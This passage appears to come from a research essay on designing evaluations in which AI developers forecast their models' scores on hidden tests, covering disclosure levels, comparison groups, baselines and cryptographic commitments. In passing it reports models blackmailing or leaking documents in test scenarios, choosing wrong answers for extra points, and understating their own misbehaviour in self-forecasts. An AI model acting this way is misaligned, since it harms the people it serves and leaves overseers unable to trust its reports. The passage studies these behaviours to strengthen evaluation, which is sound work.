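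Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimated the size of changes, because the lines fitted to predicted against actual changes had slopes below 1. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, so for an actual change of 2 standard deviations it predicted about 1.2 on average. But forecasters with incomplete information should predict cautiously. If their predictions are the best possible given what they know, the slope equals R², which for Opus 5.5 would be 0.49. Fitting actual against predicted changes instead gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change was about 0.8 on average, so its predictions were slightly too bold. This matters when comparing levels of disclosure, because forecasters who know less should stay closer to the average even if they understand the model equally well.

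Forecasters given the same information could also predict opposite effects. One task was to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that recorded the giver's username, if known. This presumably gives away the answer, since a request has a giver only if someone sent a pizza. The score improved by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96, and Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54.

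As in a prediction evaluation, the forecasters in this study started from a known score and predicted a new one. But here the program changed and the test stayed the same, whereas a prediction evaluation changes only the test. The forecasters needed to understand how training works more than how a finished model generalises.

### Background facts about scientific experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) varied background information more systematically, but for experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote 405 questions from papers published after March 2025. Each question described the experimental set-up and the measurements, and the specialists also listed background facts they considered relevant. Fifteen language models answered the questions without web access under five conditions: no background, the specialists' facts, background the model wrote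 for itself, both kinds, and only the specialists' facts that the model did not already know.

A separate group of human experts answered the same questions in their own fields twice, first without the background facts and then with them. The table shows results for these experts and six of the models. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Forecaster | Correct, no background | Correct, specialists' facts | Correct, own background | Confidence, no background | Confidence, specialists' facts |
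|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 25.4% | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 19.2% | 4.05 | 4.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| o3-mini | 19.8% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 4.38 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 4.66 | 4.64 |
| Human experts | 20.3% | 21.0% | not tested | 2.98 | 3.10 |

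The specialists' facts raised accuracy for every model, by about 3 points on average. On 405 questions, a single model's score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any one gain. The human experts improved by less than a point, from 82 correct answers to 85. They may have been reluctant to change their first answers, which would make the facts seem less useful than they were.

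Some of the background facts were much more useful than others. One question asked how two species of capuchin monkey would compare in social tolerance and problem-solving. The correct answer was that white-faced capuchins would show lower levels of both, and the background strongly hinted at this by mentioning the other species' notable social tolerance. Another question asked how three copper catalysts would affect the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide at two temperatures. Its background covered growing interest in greener propellants and savings on safety and disposal, which don't help forecasters choose between the answers. The 3-point average combines both kinds of background, so organisers can't use it to estimate how much a well-chosen fact would help.

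Restating facts that a model already knew also helped. The models knew more than 70% of the specialists' facts, but nearly every model did better with the full list than with only the facts it didn't know. GPT-5.2 answered 22.8% correctly with the full list and 19.5% with the shorter one. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that repeating a known fact draws attention to it and makes the question less ambiguous. In the arithmetic example, a forecaster may know that irrelevant numbers confuse the model but not think of them until the organiser mentions them.

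Sehwag and colleagues report that self-written background usually reduced accuracy, but it helped some models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst result was for o3-mini, whose accuracy fell by almost 5 points while its average confidence rose slightly, from 4.38 to 4.46. A forecaster who fills the gaps in a brief disclosure with plausible guesses may have the same problem.

These questions resemble a prediction evaluation less than Bansal and colleagues' experiments do, because the outcomes concern nature rather than an AI model. The background facts were also general knowledge about each subject, whereas the organiser of a prediction evaluation discloses facts about the test itself. The study is better evidence of how forecasters use extra information than of which details of a hidden test they need.

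### Examples, statistics and a written report

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison between examples and a description in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They also used MLE-bench, but showed the forecaster two programs for the same task and asked which would score higher. They made 18,438 pairs from 895 programs collected for 26 tasks.

The researchers varied what they told the forecaster about the data. They could add a few raw samples or a set of statistics. To produce the statistics, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that analysed the data, and a person checked that it had run without errors. GPT-5.1 then turned the output into a written report. For example, if 91.5% of the examples belonged to one class and 8.5% to the other, GPT-5.1 would warn of a severe imbalance and recommend a different measure of success. As a control, the researchers paired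 programs with information unrelated to the task.

| Information given with the task and the two programs | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56.7% |
| Unrelated information | 56.8% |
| Statistics about the data | 59.0% |
| Written report based on the statistics | 61.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Adding raw samples to the programs did not significantly improve accuracy. Adding unrelated information made almost no difference either, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the gains from the statistics and the report. The differences are less certain than they would be with 18,438 independent pairs, because each program appears in many pairs and there are only 26 tasks.

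Zheng and colleagues attribute the report's advantage to language models' difficulty with raw numbers. But the report also contained GPT-5.1's interpretation of the statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using words from the effect of adding advice. An organiser must similarly decide whether to write only "half the problems contain an irrelevant number" or to add "which often misleads language models". The addition would probably improve forecasts, but partly by giving forecasters some of the understanding the evaluation is meant to measure.

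Sample items might still be useful in a prediction evaluation, even though raw samples failed. A few rows from a large table reveal very little about its overall statistics, but even one sample item can show what a problem looks like. Bansal and colleagues added the description and the rows at the same time, so their study can't settle the question.

In the same study, running both programs and comparing their scores on a held-out part of the available data identified the better one 72.2% of the time. This could take hours, and it sometimes picked the wrong program because the held-out data did not perfectly match the final test. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5% of the time after reading the programs and the report, so the extra information closed only part of the gap between reading the programs and running them.

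The task is still quite different from forecasting generalisation, because forecasters can choose the better of two programs without estimating either score. Even a forecaster who was wrong about both scores by 20 points could choose correctly.

### Hints in the way a question is asked

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected forecasts of the results of three planned studies in development economics. They randomly varied how they asked for the forecasts, but not what they disclosed about the studies. Some forecasters first saw an example with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and others saw one with 0.3. Forecasters answered in standard deviations or in the study's own units, and either typed a number or moved a slider with a narrow or wide range.

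The forecasts were mostly robust to these differences, but people given wider sliders tended to make higher forecasts. The increase appeared throughout the distribution of forecasts, so the narrow slider's limit on high numbers can't be the only reason. Some forecasters may have taken the ends of the slider as a clue to what the researchers considered possible. In the arithmetic example, a slider from 50% to 100% might discourage forecasters from considering how badly the model could do, even if the organiser intended no hint.

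Multiple-choice questions give a larger hint, because they list the possible outcomes. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options and asked for free-form answers, accuracy dropped for nearly every model. Some of this drop comes from losing lucky guesses, since a random choice among three or four options is right 25% to 33% of the time, but the options also show forecasters which outcomes to consider. Similarly, asking "will irrelevant numbers reduce the score by more than 20 points?" reveals that the test contains irrelevant numbers, even if the organiser didn't mention them in the description.

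### Who benefits from more information

Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that information helps forecasters who are already good. The three models that benefited from the code change also improved when allowed to reason for longer. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, while Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3's hardly changed.

The gains from background facts in Sehwag and colleagues' study followed a different pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy without the facts but gained only 2 points from them, while the much less accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 6. The reason may be that only a capable forecaster can work out what a code change implies, whereas a relevant fact leaves less to work out. The difference between raw samples and a written report in Zheng and colleagues' study fits this explanation, but none of these researchers tested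 it directly.

If the explanation is right, the kind of detail an organiser adds affects what the forecasts measure. Disclosing a generator's code could widen the gap between forecasters who can work out its consequences and those who can't, whereas describing those consequences in words could narrow it by giving everyone the conclusions.

Formal expertise is a poor guide to who will forecast well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) report in *Predicting Experimental Results* that academic rank, citations, field and experience of the relevant context did not improve accuracy. Experts as a group predicted experimental results better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments. The researchers also identified, partly from effort and confidence, some non-experts who did better than the experts on new forecasts. An organiser should therefore judge whether a disclosure is sufficient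 by the forecasts, not by the forecasters' credentials.

Receiving the specialists' facts barely changed the average confidence of either models or people in Sehwag and colleagues' study, the only one that reports confidence both before and after forecasters were given more information. But the models were already far too confident. Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence at 4.4 out of 5 while answering about a quarter of the questions correctly.

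People were much better at recognising when they had enough information. The human experts correctly answered about 5% of the questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of those they considered very feasible. Models also did better on the questions people rated as more feasible. Experts thus seem able to judge in advance whether a given set of facts is enough to support a forecast, even when they usually can't make the forecast themselves.

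### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well forecasters predict a model's generalisation depending on whether they are given the axis of shift, a description, examples or the generator for the same hidden tests. Zheng and colleagues came closest to comparing these forms of disclosure. They compared raw samples with statistics and a written report, but the outcome they measured was a choice between two programs. Park and colleagues studied forecasts of benchmark scores, which are closer to predictions of generalisation, but used only one form of disclosure. *Strangers to Themselves* varied how much it disclosed about the tests, but asked models to predict only their own behaviour.

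Bansal, Sehwag and Zheng and their colleagues also did not let forecasters run anything while preparing a forecast. Their results show how information affects reasoning, but not how much it helps a forecaster who can run simulations. Fuller disclosure could help a forecaster with model access much more.

Bansal and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Wang and colleagues, in which language models better predicted the gain from changes to code and settings when given records of past experiments. The equivalent in a prediction evaluation would be more initial evaluations, so an organiser might be able to improve forecasts by releasing more known results without disclosing anything more about the hidden test.

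The effects in these studies are small, so comparing forms of disclosure directly would require many forecasts. Researchers would need about 1,800 independent yes-or-no forecasts for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, the gap between Zheng and colleagues' lowest and highest conditions.

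## Setting the level of disclosure and checking it

Nobody has published a comparison of the four forms of disclosure, so an organiser has to find a workable level by trial. One way is to give the team under test and three comparison groups the same disclosure and see how well each group forecasts with it.

### Three comparison groups

The uninformed group is the control group Chan suggested, whose members know only basic facts about the model. He thinks a team that predicts worse than such a group probably doesn't understand how its model's results generalise.

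The organiser tells the rebuilders, who can run the model, to write a copy of the test, run it and report the score. If they forecast as well as the team under test, the organiser has disclosed too much, because the team could have got its result the same way. The rebuilders have to make a real effort, because if they work for an afternoon on a copy that would take a developer a month, their errors will make the disclosure look safer than it is.

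The experts forecast how a different model, whose behaviour people already understand well, will perform on the same hidden tests. If their forecasts are inaccurate, the organiser has probably disclosed too little. This group checks Chan's condition that accurate forecasts should remain possible for a well-understood model, though Chan doesn't propose the group himself.

It is hard to say which models are well understood, because good forecasts are the main evidence of understanding. To avoid circular reasoning, the organiser can recruit people who have already predicted a model's results accurately on several other kinds of test, where they could see every item but couldn't run the model.

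Using an artificial model with known rules takes less work. For the arithmetic test, it could be a short program that solves ordinary problems as often as the straight line predicts and spoils 45% of its otherwise correct answers when a problem contains an irrelevant number. Anyone who reads the rules understands the program completely, so if their forecast is off by 18.5 points when they are told only the problem lengths, the error comes entirely from the disclosure. But the program reacts only to features its author thought of, so it can't show that a description has left out something else that affects real models.

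### Comparing the errors

Suppose an organiser tries all four forms of disclosure and gets these average errors, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

| Disclosure | Uninformed group | Rebuilders | Team under test | Team's lead over uninformed group | Team's lead over rebuilders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis of shift | 20 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Description | 15 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Examples | 14 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
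| Generator | 13 | 2 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

The team beats the uninformed group at every level, so a comparison with that group alone would suggest that any level of disclosure is acceptable. But the team beats the rebuilders only when the organiser discloses the axis or the description. If the organiser discloses examples, anyone who can run the model does as well as the team. If the organiser discloses the generator, the rebuilders do better, and a team whose error fell to 2 points would probably have run the generator too.

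The experts' results help the organiser choose between the axis and the description. If the experts miss by 11 points with the axis and 4 with the description, the team's 12-point error with the axis is close to the best anyone could manage, and it would be unfair to fail the team for it. The description is then the better choice, even though the team beats the rebuilders by only 2 points.

A lead that small takes many hidden tests to confirm. If the difference between the two groups' errors has a standard deviation of 6 points across hidden tests, the organiser needs about 70 tests for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point lead, compared with about ten for a 6-point lead.

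There may be no workable level of disclosure. If the information experts need to forecast well is also enough for the rebuilders to match the team, the organiser has to restrict access to the model or choose a test that is harder to copy.

### Real results for similar groups

*Strangers to Themselves* provides the closest real data. In it, language models forecast how their own behaviour would vary across conditions, such as different school subjects or scenarios. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", which is roughly equivalent to using the uninformed group. They then had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios and ran the target models on them, which is the equivalent of rebuilding. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates, averaged over nine evaluations.

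| Method | With a description | With the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model predicts AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Researchers run the model on new scenarios | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The models' forecasts of themselves were no better than the generic forecasts at either level of disclosure, so there was no sign of special self-knowledge. More disclosure helped the models that reasoned about the test, but it did not help the rebuilt scenarios.

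On one evaluation, which puts models in situations where they might resort to blackmail or leak documents, rebuilding worked much better from a description alone (a correlation of 0.56) than with the real items as a guide (0.27). When GPT-5.5 had the real items, it reproduced the format of an email inbox but rarely the pressure that made models misbehave. An organiser therefore can't assume that every extra detail will help rebuilders.

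The researchers also tried adding a full account of how they measured each behaviour, without showing any items. This did not improve the self-forecasts of the six smaller models. When the account made a behaviour sound worse, some models forecast that they would not show it. One model's average forecast of how often it would choose a wrong answer for extra points fell from 75% to zero. Developers also have a reason to understate their own model's misbehaviour, so an organiser should check the direction of their forecast errors as well as the size.

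### Baselines that know only the test

Once the organiser discloses the test, a forecaster can do well by recognising which tests almost any model scores highly on. Tianyi Qiu encountered a version of this problem while training language models to predict how further training would change their own behaviour, in a preliminary study for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The first experiment used 100 areas of advice, such as careers, education and finance. Training a model to give harmful advice in one area can make it give harmful advice in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The predictor had to forecast how much this effect would spread from one area to another for a given pair.

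1. Qiu split the areas into two sets of 50 and trained the predictor on all 2,500 pairings within one set.
2. For a new pairing, the predictor read sample questions and answers from the area used for training, then answered questions from the other area as a model trained on those samples would.
3. Another copy of the model actually went through the training and answered the same questions.
4. A judge model rated both sets of answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, and the difference was the forecast error.

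Qiu compared the predictor with two baselines made by shuffling the real results. The test-only baseline reflected how evil the answers in each test area tended to be, but not which area the model had trained on. The training-only baseline reflected the effect of each training area, but not which area the questions came from.

A predictor with 4 billion parameters had smaller errors than both baselines. One with 0.5 billion had larger errors than both, mainly because its ratings were on the wrong scale. Its correlation, which isn't affected by such errors, was higher than the training-only baseline's but not the test-only baseline's, which was almost perfect. The choice of training area hardly changed this small model's answers, so the test area alone nearly determined the result. Without the test-only baseline, readers could have mistaken the predictor's correlation for evidence that it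 had learned how training generalises.

The larger model's success is also limited evidence, because people can easily guess that a model trained on bad career advice will give bad financial advice. Qiu wanted to try the method on surprising kinds of generalisation, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

In a prediction evaluation, the organiser can build similar baselines from other models' scores. For example, five other models might average 88% on the known arithmetic tests and 58% on the hidden one.

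| Baseline | Calculation | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the model | Its average on the known tests | 93% | 29 points |
| Knows only the test | Other models' average on the hidden test | 58% | 6 points |
| Combines the two | 93 − (88 − 58) | 63% | 1 point |

A team that misses by 3 points has forecast well, but that isn't evidence that it knows anything specific to this model. The hidden test affects all the models in much the same way, so there is little to know about this one in particular. The organiser should look for tests on which models differ more.

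*Strangers to Themselves* gives a formula for this:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and c is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The researchers' estimates ranged from about 0.04 on general knowledge questions to 0.97 on a test of whether agents break company policy. These estimates are upper limits and depend on which other models the researchers included.

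In this study, the average of other models' behaviour beat the models' self-forecasts as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.53 with the target's behaviour. The researchers don't require forecasters to beat this baseline, since it uses results that the forecasters never saw.

### Disclosing in stages

An organiser with only one team can compare several levels by disclosing the test in stages. The team learns the axis of shift and submits a sealed forecast, then receives the description and submits another, and so on up to the generator. Nobody opens the forecasts or reveals results until the team has submitted its last forecast, so the organiser can't adapt the next disclosure to the team's previous answer.

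In the arithmetic example, a team might forecast 82.5% after hearing the lengths and 67.5% after reading the description. The 15-point drop shows how much the team expected irrelevant numbers to hurt the model. If another team stayed at 82.5% until it received the generator and then moved to 64%, it probably ran the generator.

Forecasters may be reluctant to give up their earlier answers, as the human experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study may have been, so later forecasts can understate the value of the extra information. A team that can run the model also has time to rebuild the test between stages, but disclosing details late leaves less time for this. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text, plan to release hidden tasks shortly before the submission deadline, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

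If many teams take part, the organiser can assign each one to a single level at random. No team then has an earlier answer to defend, and the better teams will be concentrated at one level only by chance. But this design needs many more teams. If teams' average errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the organiser needs about 11 teams at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between levels, and about 98 to detect a 2-point difference. As a compromise, the organiser can start each team at a random level and then take it through the fuller ones. The first forecasts then provide a randomised comparison, and the later ones add to it.

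A regulator examining one developer can instead randomise the level of disclosure across tests. Of 40 hidden tests, ten might come with only the axis, ten with a description, ten with examples and ten with the generator. The tests have to differ enough that the generator for one doesn't reveal another.

Some results from a trial run won't replicate. In early data for *Strangers to Themselves*, access to the real items raised the correlation for rebuilt scenarios by 0.22. The researchers recorded this as one of their expectations before scoring a separate set of data, where the difference was −0.01. An organiser who uses a trial to choose a disclosure level should therefore include the comparison groups in the real evaluation.

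### Fingerprinting the test

An organiser who dislikes a forecast could swap in a different test before grading, and a team that forecast badly could claim that this had happened. Publishing a fingerprint of the test file beforehand guards against both. The standard function SHA-256 computes this fingerprint, which is a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives it too. After grading, the organiser publishes the file so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one published earlier.

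Cryptographers call this kind of promise a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can later pass off different contents as the original.

A plain fingerprint binds the organiser to the file but may not hide its contents. A team with the generator and its settings could use the published fingerprint to search for the seed, just as it could use a sample item. The organiser can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the file before computing the fingerprint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the random string hides the contents, while SHA-256 makes the commitment binding. Teams can seal their forecasts the same way, and they need the random string even more, since a rival would have only 101 whole-number percentages to try.

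Researchers already take similar precautions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* froze three of its four test sets with fingerprints before evaluating any model. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten research-level mathematics questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time before releasing them.

An organiser who publishes the whole file can't use the test again. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to reveal only part of it. The organiser gives each item its own fingerprint and random string, then publishes the list of fingerprints and the probability of revealing each item. Random numbers from a public source that the organiser doesn't control then determine which items are revealed, so the organiser can't show only the tidiest ones. NIST, the American standards agency, also notes that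 evaluators can share data on a representative subset of tasks and still preserve a held-out test set.

With 400 arithmetic problems and a 15% chance of revealing each, outsiders would see about 60. If half the problems contain an irrelevant number, the share among those 60 will typically be within about 6 points of 50%, which is close enough to expose a badly wrong description. If the description leaves out a kind of problem that makes up 5% of the test, outsiders would also very probably see at least one example of it.

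Someone still has to read the revealed items, because a matching fingerprint shows only that nobody changed the file. The organiser should also fingerprint the scoring program, the prompts and the disclosure. Each evaluation should have a published fingerprint for only one test, because an organiser who published fingerprints for three could later reveal whichever test gave the most convenient result.

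Counting features in the revealed items can confirm what the description states, but it may miss what it leaves out. To find such omissions, the organiser can record the experts' forecasts, then have them read the items and forecast again, still without running anything or seeing results. If their error falls from 9 points to 3, the description lacked something important. If it stays at 9, the description probably wasn't the problem, and either the test is very noisy or the experts know their model less well than the organiser thought.

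The model needs a fingerprint too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes how an insurance company could pass an audit with one model and then serve customers with another. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before committing to a model. In a prediction evaluation, the developer should commit to the model before seeing the disclosure, because a developer who has seen it could train the model to behave predictably on the kind of item it describes.

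### Internal exercises and regulators' tests

A developer testing its own staff may not need all of these precautions. Chan expects the incentive to cheat by running the tests to be strongest when a regulator examines a developer. In an internal exercise, a team that simulates the test mainly misleads its own employer, so the organiser can disclose more, ask the team not to run the model, and check the computing logs afterwards. But the team again has an incentive to simulate the test if a launch date or a bonus depends on the forecast.

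Internal exercises are also a good place to try out different levels of disclosure. Similarly, the *First Proof* researchers set no rules for their first ten mathematics problems and graded no solutions, then used what they had learned to design a formal benchmark (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

A regulator can't just copy the disclosure level that worked in an internal trial, because a developer whose product launch depends on the result will put more effort into rebuilding the test than colleagues did. In the invented table, the rebuilders miss by 8 points with a description and the team by 6. If extra effort cut the rebuilders' error to 5, a description would no longer keep their error above the team's. The regulator would then have to disclose less, which makes honest forecasts less accurate, or supervise the developer's access to the model.

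Chan asks whether penalties for poor predictions would lead developers to spend more on understanding their models. They might, but developers will probably spend the money on rebuilding the test if that is cheaper. He also questions whether regulators have the expertise and resources to run prediction evaluations, and using three comparison groups makes them more expensive. Language models could replace the uninformed group and write the rebuilders' tests, but running those tests on an unreleased model would require the developer's cooperation.

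Regulators can at least keep the hidden test items from the developer. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations of its Gemini model, in which outside evaluators can't see the model's weights and Google can't see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the prompts came from non-public sets held by MLCommons, a benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. A regulator could use the same method to grade forecasts without giving the developer the test. This method would not stop a developer from rebuilding the test from the disclosure, since the developer still has the model.
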